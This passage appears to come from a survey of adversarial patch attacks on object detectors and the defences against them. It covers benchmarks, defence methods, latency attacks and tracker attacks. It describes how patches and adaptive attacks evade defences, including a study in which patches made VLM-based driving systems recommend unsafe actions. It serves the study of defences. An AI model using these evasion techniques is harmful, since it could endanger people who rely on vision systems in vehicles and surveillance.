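| Adversarial training with faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
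| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT's training included no patterned clothing, so its results on the two textures are good evidence that the resistance extends to new kinds of attack. (Two other tables in the paper give 63.3 for the repeating texture instead of 60.2.) Training with patches alone gave an AP of 1.6 against the repeating texture. Adding the faint noise raised it to 24.9, and selecting the most influential squares produced the rest of the gain.

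PBCAT helped less consistently on other detectors. On the single-stage detector FCOS, it raised AP against the patch only from 53.9 to 58.0. On the transformer-based DN-DETR, AP was 56.8 against the camouflage but only 16.8 against the repeating texture.

Stronger clothing might also defeat PBCAT. The earlier adversarial training kept an AP of 30.5 and 39.6 against the two textures, but only 6.0 against clothes that Zhang and colleagues designed specifically to beat it. Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against clothes designed to beat PBCAT. They report that it found people wearing adversarial clothing in most frames of four videos, but the videos came from the designers of the earlier textures, so the clothes were not made to fool PBCAT.

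### Patches made against hardened detectors

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied repeated rounds of attack and defence. They made a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on pictures containing it, made a new patch against the hardened detector, and continued to a sixth round of patches. AP for people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.59 on clean pictures and 0.52 with plain grey patches.

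In the simplest version, the defender trained on only the latest patch. Adversarial patches then lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16, across all combinations of patches and detectors. Training on three new patches per round helped, but the next detector was less robust to the previous round's patches. Keeping all the old patches in the training set prevented this. Even then, new patches made against the hardened detectors lowered their performance.

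Hardening a detector can also help the attacker make better patches for other models. Bayer and colleagues tested the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. When the defender trained on only the latest patches, second-round patches did more damage than first-round ones, but later ones became weaker. When the defender also trained on older patches, the damage tended to grow over the rounds, though unevenly.

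These results don't show that PBCAT would fail on YOLOv10. Bayer and colleagues trained each detector on at most 15 finished patches, which took about three and a half hours each to make, whereas PBCAT creates new attacks throughout training. A detector can learn to recognise 15 patterns without learning to resist others. But patches made against PBCAT also reduced its AP from 95.4 to 77.6.

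## 2025: Eleven defences tested on the same patches

Several of these defences performed best in the paper that introduced them. *PAD* reports better protection than SAC, Jedi and ObjectSeeker. Lin and colleagues report that NutNet was on average over 2.4 times as effective at stopping hiding attacks as four other defences, and over 4.7 times as effective at stopping appearing attacks. Such results depend heavily on the test. SAC restored almost 90% of the lost accuracy in its own paper, but only about a third in Lin and colleagues' test, which used a different detector, pictures and patches.

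In 2025, Zheng and colleagues published the first benchmark, or common test, for patch defences on object detectors. They found that earlier papers had used different settings, attacks and patch positions. Some had measured only how well a defence located patches, and many had ignored running time, patch size or printed patches.

### What the benchmark contains

Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches against 11 detectors. They ran eight methods against every detector (88 patches) and the other five against one or two detectors each (six patches). They pasted each patch into 1,000 pictures from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 pictures of 416 by 416 pixels. In the hiding attacks, every person in a picture wears the patch. The attacker has white-box access to the detector but prepares for a defence only in the adaptive tests.

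Three of the attacks are versions of T-SEA and two are versions of Hu and colleagues' repeating texture, so there are fewer distinct attacks than the total. The newest detector tested is YOLOv7, from 2022.

The main comparison covers nine defences without proofs, and Zheng and colleagues had to change some of them. Local gradients smoothing normally darkens sharp texture, but they used it only to locate the patch, which the program then painted over. Ad-YOLO normally detects people and patches in the same pass, and they used it as a separate patch finder for the attacked detector. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so they rebuilt part of it from the paper, and its scores may not reflect the original.

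### Results against hiding attacks

The table gives the AP for people at an IoU of 0.5. The lowest result is the worst across all combinations of detector and attack.

| Defence | Mean under attack | Lowest under attack | Mean on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | Not given | 92.7 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| Local gradients smoothing (locating only) | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 |
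| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 |
| Z-Mask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 |

The means of the top three defences are too close to rank them. NAPGuard had the highest mean on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. Their worst results differ more, and NutNet's was clearly the highest. Eight of the nine defences had their lowest result on DDETR, a transformer-based detector, and the ninth, PAD, had its lowest on CenterNet.

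NutNet did well on average but failed on YOLOv7. The patches were weakest against this detector, leaving an AP of 65.1 without a defence, and NutNet lowered it to 63.7. On clean pictures NutNet cut YOLOv7's AP from 95.6 to 87.2, so it probably masked harmless parts of the scene, which offset the benefit of masking the patches. NAPGuard raised YOLOv7's AP under attack to 77.7.

The starting figure of 30.7 probably exaggerates the improvement. Zheng and colleagues list the AP without a defence separately for five of the eight attacks they ran against every detector, and the average is 51.9. Even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be about 32, so the 30.7 may leave out some of the weaker attacks. NutNet's average over the five listed attacks is 76.5, the same as its overall mean, so its gain on them is about 25 points, compared with the 46 calculated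 from the table.

The lowest results also seem to exclude the attacks that the researchers ran against only one or two detectors. One of these attacks, the pattern from Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts, reduced AP with SAC to 4.2, below the 20.6 in the table. With NutNet, AP against this pattern was 64.1.

### Why the best patch finder was not the best defence

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence, while NutNet was only average at this. Yet NutNet had the lowest attack success rate. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each defence's mask with the true patch, pixel by pixel:

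overlap = Σ TP / Σ (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of patch pixels the mask covers, FP is the number of other pixels it covers, and FN is the number of patch pixels it misses, each summed over all pictures. A second version calculates the overlap for each picture and then averages these values, so that large patches don't dominate the result.

Both versions penalise a missed patch pixel and a wrongly masked background pixel equally, although the two errors affect the detector very differently. In an invented example, a patch covers 10,000 pixels. One mask covers 2,000 of those pixels and nothing else, for an overlap of 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2. Another covers the whole patch and 40,000 pixels of wall, for an overlap of 10,000 / 50,000 = 0.2. The first mask probably leaves the person hidden from the detector, while the second removes the patch and otherwise covers only wall.

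The results for Thys and colleagues' patch fit this explanation. SAC, PAD and NutNet all had an overlap of about 21%, but AP was 52.4 with SAC, 68.4 with PAD and 72.3 with NutNet. SAC tends to draw small masks, and PAD tends to mask a lot of background. NAPGuard's overlap was 65.2%, three times NutNet's, but its AP was only two points higher at 74.4.

Defences located large patches more easily than small ones, but AP after masking was lower for large patches, as one would expect when the mask covers more of the person. The filling used for the masked area made little difference. Black worked somewhat better than grey, and inpainting helped some defences but not others.

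### Time per image

SAC was the fastest defence at 44 milliseconds per image, followed by Ad-YOLO at 62 and NutNet at 71. Z-Mask took 417 milliseconds. All of them took longer than the 33 milliseconds available for each frame of video at 30 frames per second. At 71 milliseconds per image, a system could process about 14 frames per second, enough to check every third frame of that video.

PAD took about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video would take 15 minutes. *DisPatch* (2025), which introduces another defence based on an image generator, reports an average of more than a minute per image for PAD in a separate test. PAD is therefore useful only for recorded images, although its accuracy is close to NutNet's.

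Zheng and colleagues do not name the hardware, so these times are more reliable as a rough ranking than as absolute figures. Lin and colleagues report that NutNet adds only 8% to the detector's running time and that the two together run at 41 frames per second, which is within the frame budget. The figure for Ad-YOLO also includes the time taken to run it as a separate network.

### Why natural-looking patches are hard to find

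The next table shows how four defences performed against five attacks. It gives the AP for people, as before.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Repeating texture | 44.4 | 58.8 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| Naturalistic patch from 2021 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
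| Naturalistic patch from a diffusion model | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

The naturalistic patches did much less damage, but the defences also reversed less of it. SAC had almost no effect on them. The gains were small partly because there was little to restore. PAD regained 13 of the 21 points lost to the diffusion-model patch, about the same share as for the patch of Thys and colleagues. NAPGuard regained only 3 of those 21 points, even though it targets naturalistic patches.

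Earlier researchers had attributed this difficulty to high frequencies, the fine detail where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. They thought that most patches have unusual fine detail, while the detail in naturalistic patches resembles their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in both kinds of patch and found little difference.

They propose that naturalistic patches are hard to find because they differ from the patches the finders were trained on. They tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of pictures by the features an image-recognition network computes. A low value means the sets are similar. Among patches made against Faster R-CNN, the three ordinary kinds were 57 to 75 from one another, while the two naturalistic kinds were 149 to 173 from the ordinary ones. However, both naturalistic patches show a dog,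 so the subject of the picture may account for part of this distance.

The repeating texture made against YOLOv2, which Zheng and colleagues list as an exception, is better evidence. It does not look natural, but it was 142 to 163 away from the other ordinary patches, and it also evaded the trained finders. With NAPGuard, YOLOv2's AP was 47.5 against this texture, compared with 68.4 against the patch of Thys and colleagues and 72.9 against T-SEA. A pattern can therefore evade a trained finder by being unfamiliar, even if a person would notice it at once.

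### Retraining on more kinds of patch

Training on more kinds of patches should help if unfamiliar patches are the problem. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of their pictures and tested them on the rest. AP rose by an average of 15.1 points over seven attacks. The average gain was 9.6 points for the five attacks included in the training, but the test pictures probably contained the same patches against new backgrounds.

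The researchers left two clothing patterns out of the training, Wu and colleagues' sweatshirt pattern and the adversarial T-shirt pattern. The table gives AP before and after retraining.

| Defence | Sweatshirt pattern, before | Sweatshirt pattern, after | T-shirt pattern, before | T-shirt pattern, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
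| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

The average gain on these unseen patterns was 28.7 points, mostly because the defences had started so low, though Ad-YOLO remained weak. Without SAC's improvement on the sweatshirt pattern, the average gain is 21 points.

Training SAC on GAP, an older dataset, achieved much of the improvement that the new dataset did. GAP has 25 kinds of patch and about 9,300 pictures, and training on it raised SAC's AP to 63.2 on the sweatshirt pattern and 45.1 on the T-shirt pattern. Apricot, another older dataset, has 60 kinds of patch but only about 1,000 pictures, and training on it made NAPGuard worse on both patterns.

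These results are good evidence that varied training helps against some new patches. But both unseen patterns are garish designs from 2019, made with methods similar to those used for several patches in the training set. Holding back all the naturalistic patches would have been a harder test, which Zheng and colleagues don't report.

### Adaptive attacks

Zheng and colleagues repeated the original papers' adaptive attacks on SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, and designed new ones for the other defences. Against Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the finder's output to the attack's loss, so that the patch had to fool both the finder and the object detector. Against local gradients smoothing, they made the patch smoother.

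The attack easily bypassed SAC, although a similar attack in SAC's own paper lowered mAP by only one point. Resistance in one setting may therefore not carry over to another. PAD was largely unaffected, and DIFFender resisted the attack better than NutNet.

Z-Mask and Jedi also resisted attack, because evading them weakens the patch. Zheng and colleagues say PAD and DIFFender resisted because it is hard to optimise a patch against them. PAD relies on a large segmentation model, which prevented the researchers from calculating how to improve the patch, and DIFFender's image generator adds randomness, so each run is different.

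That kind of protection is much weaker, because it depends on the attacker's method. Chiang and colleagues had got past a similar obstacle in digital watermarking. An attacker might also train a simpler copy of PAD and optimise the patch against the copy, or find a patch by trial and error, as black-box attackers do. If a defence is random, the attacker can average over many runs, as patch makers average over viewpoints. Against DIFFender this would take a lot of computation, but the attacker only has to do it once, before printing the patch.

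The attack on PAD was also indirect. Zheng and colleagues constrained the patch to match its surroundings in content and texture, without using PAD's output. PAD withstood this attack, but a more direct one might succeed. The explanation for Z-Mask's and Jedi's resistance is more convincing, although both protected detectors poorly even against attackers who had not prepared for them.

### Printed patches

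Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and took 540 pictures with a phone, varying the distance (3, 6 and 9 metres), the angle and the brightness of the light. Without a defence, AP rose from 60 at 3 metres to 85 at 9 metres, so the patches weakened as the camera moved away. In brighter light, the patches were also weaker and the defences worked better.

The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Patches tend to fail at sharp angles, and the detector then finds the person with or without a defence, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the defences find patches better from the side.

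Most defences that did well in the digital tests also did well on printed patches. PAD was the exception, and many other defences outperformed it on printed patches. It found and removed the patches but often mistook people for patches and masked them too. PAD had lowered AP by only 1.3 points on clean digital pictures, so there was little sign of this problem in those tests.

PAD also has trouble with larger pictures. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested it on four datasets with higher resolution and smaller people than the benchmark. On two of them, attacks succeeded more often with PAD than without it (51% versus 38%, and 48% versus 43%).

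### Appearing attacks and certified defences

The test of appearing attacks used a patch designed to make YOLOv2 detect a person, pasted into pictures without people. YOLOv2 detected false people with an AP of 35.4, where lower is better. PAD and NutNet reduced this to zero, and NAPGuard to 1.0. With Ad-YOLO it was still 35.1, because Ad-YOLO classified the patch as a person and did not mask it. *DisPatch* found PAD weaker against appearing attacks than against hiding ones. Zheng and colleagues used only one appearing patch, so PAD's perfect score may not hold for other patches.

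They tested the two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, separately, using T-SEA patches. With one patch, YOLOv3's AP was 32.2 without a defence, 61.9 with SAC, 68.5 with DetectorGuard, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. Both certified defences did better than SAC but much worse than the best defences without proofs. With two patches, ObjectSeeker's AP fell slightly, to 68.9, and NutNet's fell to 84.0.

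But these scores cover only the patches the researchers tried, so they don't measure what ObjectSeeker's certificate adds for the objects it can certify.

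## 2023–2026: Defences that use earlier frames or run on small computers

The defences in the benchmark process each frame separately, and even the fastest one Zheng and colleagues timed exceeded the frame budget. The same patch appears in frame after frame, so a defence could reuse earlier results, as Themis does when it moves its mask with optical flow. Two later designs use earlier frames in other ways, and a third, PatchBlock, is meant for the small computers in cameras and vehicles. Their designers describe all three as suitable for real-time use.

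### Tracking a patch inside the network

Z-Mask relies partly on deep layers. By the time it finds a patch, the patch's effect has spread, so the network has to process the frame again with the patch masked. *Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2023) presents ACAT, a method that avoids this second pass on all but the first attacked frame. It finds the patch in a shallow layer, masks it there and lets the same pass continue.

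Many filters in a shallow layer respond strongly to ordinary things, so ACAT learns which ones this particular patch excites. When Z-Mask first finds the patch, ACAT takes each filter's average value inside the masked area and subtracts its average outside. It sets negative results to zero and scales the rest to weights between 0 and 1. In the next frame, it calculates a heat map

H = Σ σ² · h

where h is a filter's value at a given position, σ is that filter's weight, and the sum runs over all filters.

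In an invented example, three filters average 5, 3 and 1 on the patch and 1, 1 and 3 elsewhere. The differences are 4, 2 and −2, so the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the next frame, a position on the patch with values 6, 4 and 8 scores 6 + 0.5² × 4 + 0 = 7. A position on a hedge with values 1, 1 and 8 scores 1.25. Adding the values without weights would give 18 and 10, a much weaker contrast.

ACAT masks the features where the heat map exceeds a threshold, runs the remaining layers, and updates the weights and threshold for the next frame. If the masked area becomes very small, ACAT stops tracking and uses Z-Mask to search again.

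Rossolini and colleagues tested ACAT on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, not on object detectors, though they expect it to work for other tasks. On driving videos with a moving patch pasted in, ACAT's masks had an IoU with the patch of about 0.92 for the network BiSeNet and 0.86 for DDRNet, while Z-Mask scored between 0.66 and 0.75. ACAT had an advantage because the researchers gave it the true mask for the first frame.

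Without the weights, ACAT's IoU was at most 0.16 on BiSeNet and almost zero on DDRNet. This casts some doubt on the Themis search, which adds up all the filter values without weighting them. But these results came from layers after the first, and the researchers had designed the patches to produce weaker internal values than usual.

They also used pictures from nine simulated street scenes with an adversarial billboard. The table gives averages over the scenes. The score is the mean IoU between predicted and true pixel labels, multiplied by 100.

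| | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the attack | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| Points lost with no defence | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Points lost with Z-Mask | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Points lost with ACAT, started by Z-Mask | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Points lost with ACAT, started with the true mask | 2.0 | 0.7 |

ACAT's recovery depends heavily on the mask it starts with. These pictures were not consecutive frames, so ACAT could not update its weights as it would on video.

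ACAT does nothing until Z-Mask raises an alarm, so accuracy on clean video should be the same as with Z-Mask alone, which lowered AP only slightly in the 2025 benchmark. On a machine with Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs, ACAT took roughly half as long per attacked frame as Z-Mask. Whether that meets the frame budget depends on how fast the protected network runs on the car's hardware.

### ADAV: check whether objects have vanished

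ADAV, which Mu designed for cars, compares the detector's current output with an earlier one. A lorry that was ahead half a second ago should still be there, so if many detections vanish at once, a patch may have come into view.

For each frame, ADAV calculates the mean squared difference between YOLOv5s's raw output and its output half a second earlier. Between two clean frames, this difference averaged 25.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. When the later frame contained a patch, it averaged 46.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the difference is below a set threshold, ADAV accepts the frame and does nothing more.

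Otherwise, it calculates how much each pixel contributed to the difference and adds up the contributions in squares of 20 by 20 pixels. It masks every square whose total exceeds

median + λ · Q

where Q is the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the totals, and λ sets how cautious the defence is. If the median is 10, Q is 4 and λ is 5, the limit is 30. A square on the patch with a total of 80 is masked, and one on a shop sign with a total of 18 is not. The detector then runs again, and ADAV stores the new output for comparison with a later frame.

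On Mu's dashcam videos, ADAV raised mAP under attack from 0.22 to 0.36, recovering a little over half of what the attack had taken away. It lowered mAP on clean video from 0.46 to 0.44. Local gradients smoothing reached 0.30 under attack and 0.38 on clean video.

On a T4 graphics card, the detector alone ran at 63 frames per second. With ADAV, it ran at 56 on clean video and 20 under attack, so it would fall behind a 30-frame-per-second camera while the patch was in view.

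ADAV's first stage flagged 95% of attacked frames when the patch was near or above its full size, and 52% when it was smaller. Mu's reported accuracy and precision imply that this stage also flagged about 19% of clean frames. Most of these false alarms probably did little harm, since the second stage may find no square that stands out, but they still slow processing. At that false-alarm rate, clean video should run at about 45 frames per second, so the speed test probably had fewer false alarms.

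The comparison works only if the earlier frame is clean. ADAV assumes that the first half second of video has no patch, or that another filter has removed it. If a patch is already in view when the camera starts, the same objects are missing from both outputs, so nothing seems to have changed. A missed patch can cause the same problem later, because ADAV stores the attacked output as if it were clean. This could easily happen as a car approaches a parked lorry with a patch on it, because the patch looks small at first.

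In the test videos, the patch appears abruptly, causing the sudden change that ADAV checks for. A pedestrian already wearing a patch who steps out from behind a van would cause no such change, because the detector would not have detected that person in earlier frames.

### Failures that last for seconds

An attack detector can also use earlier frames by taking a majority vote across them. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) gives conditions under which a detector that uses past frames performs better than one that sees a single image. If a detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the detector makes the same error in all five.

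Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, found long-lasting failures in three newer driving systems built on vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and recommend an action. In a simulator, they put patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The systems recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the patch.

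The longest run of failures in each approach averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the system and scene. The researchers sampled one frame every half second, so these runs lasted roughly three to four seconds. They conclude that a vote over three to five frames would fail.

The high success rate explains part of this persistence. If each of the ten frames in an approach had a 75% chance of failure, independent of the others, the longest run of failures would average about five frames. The measured runs were longer, probably because the attacks worked best at 10 to 25 metres and a car spends several consecutive frames in that range. The result may not carry over to ordinary object detectors, but a patch that fools one over a similar range of distances would also defeat a vote over a few frames.

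ADAV could in principle handle a lasting failure, because it compares each frame with a cleaned output. But it has to detect the patch as soon as the patch takes effect, and then keep removing it.

### Checking several cameras at once

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) checks consistency between cameras as well as over time. Its network takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at the current time step and the one before, and reduces each image to a short list of numbers. One part of the network then compares the cameras, and another compares the two time steps. The network classifies the input as "clean" or as one of three kinds of attack.

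AD² classified all 4,450 simulated test cases correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per case on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 5000. The tests covered three attacks, which were electromagnetic interference, camera blur caused by sound waves, and digital changes that create ghost objects. The training data contained all three, and the attacker did not know about AD². The tests did not include printed patches, which may be harder to detect because a poster on a wall looks consistent from every camera and in every frame. A patch changes the detector's output, which AD² doesn't use.

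Even brief failures can be dangerous. When Sahu and colleagues blurred one frame in 11, one simulated car's driving score fell from 100 to 36. But these scores are noisy, since another car scored 74 without an attack and 100 under some of the attacks.

### PatchBlock: smooth the unusual blocks

*PatchBlock* judges each frame separately. It runs on a computer's main processor, the CPU, and leaves the graphics processor, the GPU, free for the detector. It slides a 50-pixel window over the picture and measures how closely the pixel values in each block are related to those in neighbouring blocks. The measure is mutual information:

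I = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a,b) is how often the values a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. If two blocks are each half black and half white and their pixels always match, the result is 1 bit. If the pixels in one block don't help predict those in the other, the result is 0. It tends to be unusually high for blocks on a patch.

An isolation forest then picks out the unusual blocks. It splits the data repeatedly until each item is alone, and outliers take fewer splits to isolate. For example, one split at 1.5 separates 2.9 from 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The standard method splits at random, whereas PatchBlock looks for splits that separate the data well, which saves time.

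PatchBlock smooths the unusual blocks by singular value decomposition, which writes a block A as a sum of simple patterns:

A = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines one column of numbers u with one row vᵀ, and s is its strength. PatchBlock keeps the strongest patterns, which together make up 85% to 90% of the total strength, and drops the rest. If the strengths are 10, 5, 3 and 2, the first three make up 18/20, or 90%. The block loses fine detail but keeps its main shapes, so smoothing a harmless block should do less damage than painting it black. A patch made of broad, smooth shapes might survive for the same reason.

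In PatchBlock's tests with YOLOv4, the patch of Thys and colleagues cut the detection score from 100% to 14.28% on INRIA and 17.07% on CASIA. PatchBlock restored the score to 92.86% on INRIA and 100% on CASIA.

The test behind these percentages appears to have been very small. After rounding, the INRIA scores equal 2/14 and 13/14, and 17.07% equals 7/41. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* counts 288 INRIA pictures in which YOLOv3 finds a person, and no whole number out of 288 gives either INRIA percentage. A larger multiple of 14 cases would also fit, and the restored score is an average precision, which need not be a simple fraction. But if the test had only 14 cases, 13 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 66% to nearly 100%.

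The evidence on classifiers is better, because it comes from 1,000 ImageNet pictures. On a laptop, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean pictures. The team reports minimal loss of accuracy on clean pictures but gives no score for them after PatchBlock has processed them. One version of *PatchBlock* assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but all the patches tested were standard, so the defence's resistance to adaptive attacks is unknown.

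### How fast is "real-time"?

The table lists measured times, which can be compared with the 33 milliseconds available per frame at 30 frames per second. PatchBlock's times come from its person-detection test, which used 416 by 416 pixel images. ADAV's times include running the detector, unlike PatchBlock's.

| Defence | Hardware | Time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAV, clean video | Nvidia T4 | 18 ms | 56 |
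| ADAV, under attack | Nvidia T4 | 50 ms | 20 |
| PatchBlock | Laptop, Intel Core i7 | 326 ms | 3.1 |
| PatchBlock | Jetson Orin | 782 ms | 1.3 |
| PatchBlock | Jetson Orin Nano | 1,384 ms | 0.7 |

Only ADAV meets the deadline, and only on clean video. PatchBlock is designed for small computers like the two Jetson boards, but on the Orin Nano about 41 new frames arrive while it processes one. A car at 60 kilometres per hour travels 23 metres in that time.

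Even when the defence runs on the CPU and the detector on the GPU, the slower of the two limits the frame rate, because each frame has to pass through PatchBlock before it reaches the detector. On the laptop, ResNet-50 takes 18 milliseconds per picture and PatchBlock takes 74, which cuts the rate from 56 pictures per second to about 14. PatchBlock processes pictures in batches of two to four to reduce idle time. This might raise the frame rate if the CPU's cores share the work, but it would not make any single frame reach the detector sooner.

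PatchBlock still uses much less time and energy than some alternatives. In the team's comparison, it took 0.32 seconds per picture and 15.8 joules per batch, while Jedi took 1.13 seconds and 48.9 joules. It could suit a camera that takes one picture every few seconds.

### Attacks that slow the system down

An attacker can also try to make the detector miss its time limit. Duplicate removal compares candidate boxes in pairs, so 100 boxes give 4,950 pairs and 10,000 give about 50 million. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered pictures to produce many false candidate boxes, which made detection on a small Jetson NX computer about ten times slower.

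*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also attacked the tracker, the program that links boxes from frame to frame. A tracker keeps lost objects in memory for a while, so false ones can pile up. In a driving simulator, the resulting delays caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for attacks on the detector alone.

Both teams mainly used faint changes to the whole frame, although Ma and colleagues got similar results in a preliminary test with a digital patch. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds when a projector cast its pattern into a real scene.

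Detectors that skip duplicate removal, such as the default YOLO26, avoid the first problem, but their trackers can still be overloaded. *TrackFlood* (2026) measured this on a Jetson AGX Orin. Changing pixels by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 slowed the tracker substantially but the whole system only modestly. Only larger changes caused severe delays.

Themis could have a similar weakness, because it runs the detector again for each suspicious region. A decoy would only need to produce strong first-layer values, without fooling the detector. On a T4, the smallest YOLO26 model would exceed the frame budget with 19 suspicious regions, and the largest with two. Han and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that tried to evade the search, but not one that tried to slow it down.

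The obvious remedy is to limit the number of candidates. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, stress that a limit must apply before the step that takes the most computation. Reporting at most 300 boxes saves little computation if the system has already compared 10,000. For Themis, the limit would have to apply before the extra detector runs. Decoys could then push the real patch off the list, so the system would also need a safe response when the list is full, such as slowing the car.

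ACAT and ADAV each run the network at most twice per frame. An attacker could force ADAV into its slow second stage, but adding more suspicious regions would not cause further detector runs. A designer could therefore plan for about 50 milliseconds per frame on a T4 and set the camera to 20 frames per second.

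## 2020–2026: Tests on driving systems and installed cameras

Most tests of patches and defences count the frames in which a detector makes an error. Whether those errors cause a crash, or let someone go unnoticed, depends on the rest of the system, so researchers have also tested patches on object trackers, simulated cars and real cars. In 2026, a security professional had a patterned car driven past a surveillance camera.

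### How a tracker bridges missed frames

A driving system passes the detector's boxes to a tracker, which links them into a path for each object. For every new frame, the tracker uses each known object's last position and speed to predict where it should be. It matches these predictions to the detector's new boxes, usually by IoU, and uses each matched box to correct the object's position and speed. If no box matches an object, the tracker keeps the object for a while and continues to predict its position.

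The tracker accepts a new object only after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes an object after R consecutive frames without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recommended setting of H = 6 and R = 60, or 0.2 and 2 seconds.

In an invented example with these settings, the tracker is already following a pedestrian when a patch takes effect. The detector misses the pedestrian for 50 frames, finds them once, and misses them for another 50. It has failed in 100 of 101 frames, but the tracker keeps the pedestrian on its list because no gap reaches 60 frames. In a second example, another pedestrian comes into view already wearing a patch, and the detector misses them in every sixth frame. It finds this pedestrian in 83% of frames but never in six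 in a row, so the tracker never adds them.

Tracking therefore protects objects that the detector found before the patch took effect, but can make things worse for the others. The protection also depends heavily on the value of R. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists an R of only 6 frames for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 5 for Autoware, another driving system. At 30 frames per second, a gap in detection of a fifth of a second would be enough to delete an object.

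### Attacks on the tracker

With R = 60, an attack that only hides an object must fool the detector continuously for two seconds. According to Jia and colleagues, this requires a success rate of over 98%, which no published attack had reached. They then showed that an attacker can defeat the tracker in far fewer frames by making it assign the object a false speed. The patch makes the detector drop the true box and report a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object.

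Suppose a parked car's box is 60 pixels wide and the false one sits 20 pixels to the right. If the tracker treats this shift as real movement, it predicts that the car will be another 20 pixels to the right in the next frame, 40 pixels from its true position. Even if the detector now works perfectly, the true and predicted boxes have an IoU of 20 / 100 = 0.2, so a tracker that requires 0.3 will not match them. For up to 60 frames, it will keep tracking a car that isn't there, and it will not track the real one until the detector has found it in six consecutive frames. The false car could make the system brake hard for two seconds, while a real car ahead could go untracked for 0.2 seconds.

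Jia and colleagues tested their attack on 20 driving clips with YOLOv3. It needed two to three frames on average and succeeded nearly every time with three. An attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time within the tracker's limit. When it did succeed, the object had usually moved relative to the camera while hidden, so it no longer matched its predicted position.

The researchers counted an attack as successful when the tracker lost the object, which need not cause a crash. They also computed the patch digitally for each attacked frame, whereas a printed patch cannot change between frames. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) extends this kind of attack to pedestrian trackers and reports better results than attacks on the detector alone.

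The choice of R is therefore a compromise, since a high value bridges longer gaps but also keeps false objects for longer. Defences that check only some frames have a related problem, because an attack could fit between checks. Themis has nine frames between key frames, and this attack needed three.

### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang and colleagues asked whether known attacks would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They tested four detectors against the method of Eykholt and colleagues and two later ones, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the driving lane from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

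They then drove a car in a simulator and randomly discarded its stop-sign detections to match those rates. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulated car missed it in 60% of frames at that distance. The car used a standard tracker and a route planner from Apollo. It approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 kilometres per hour).

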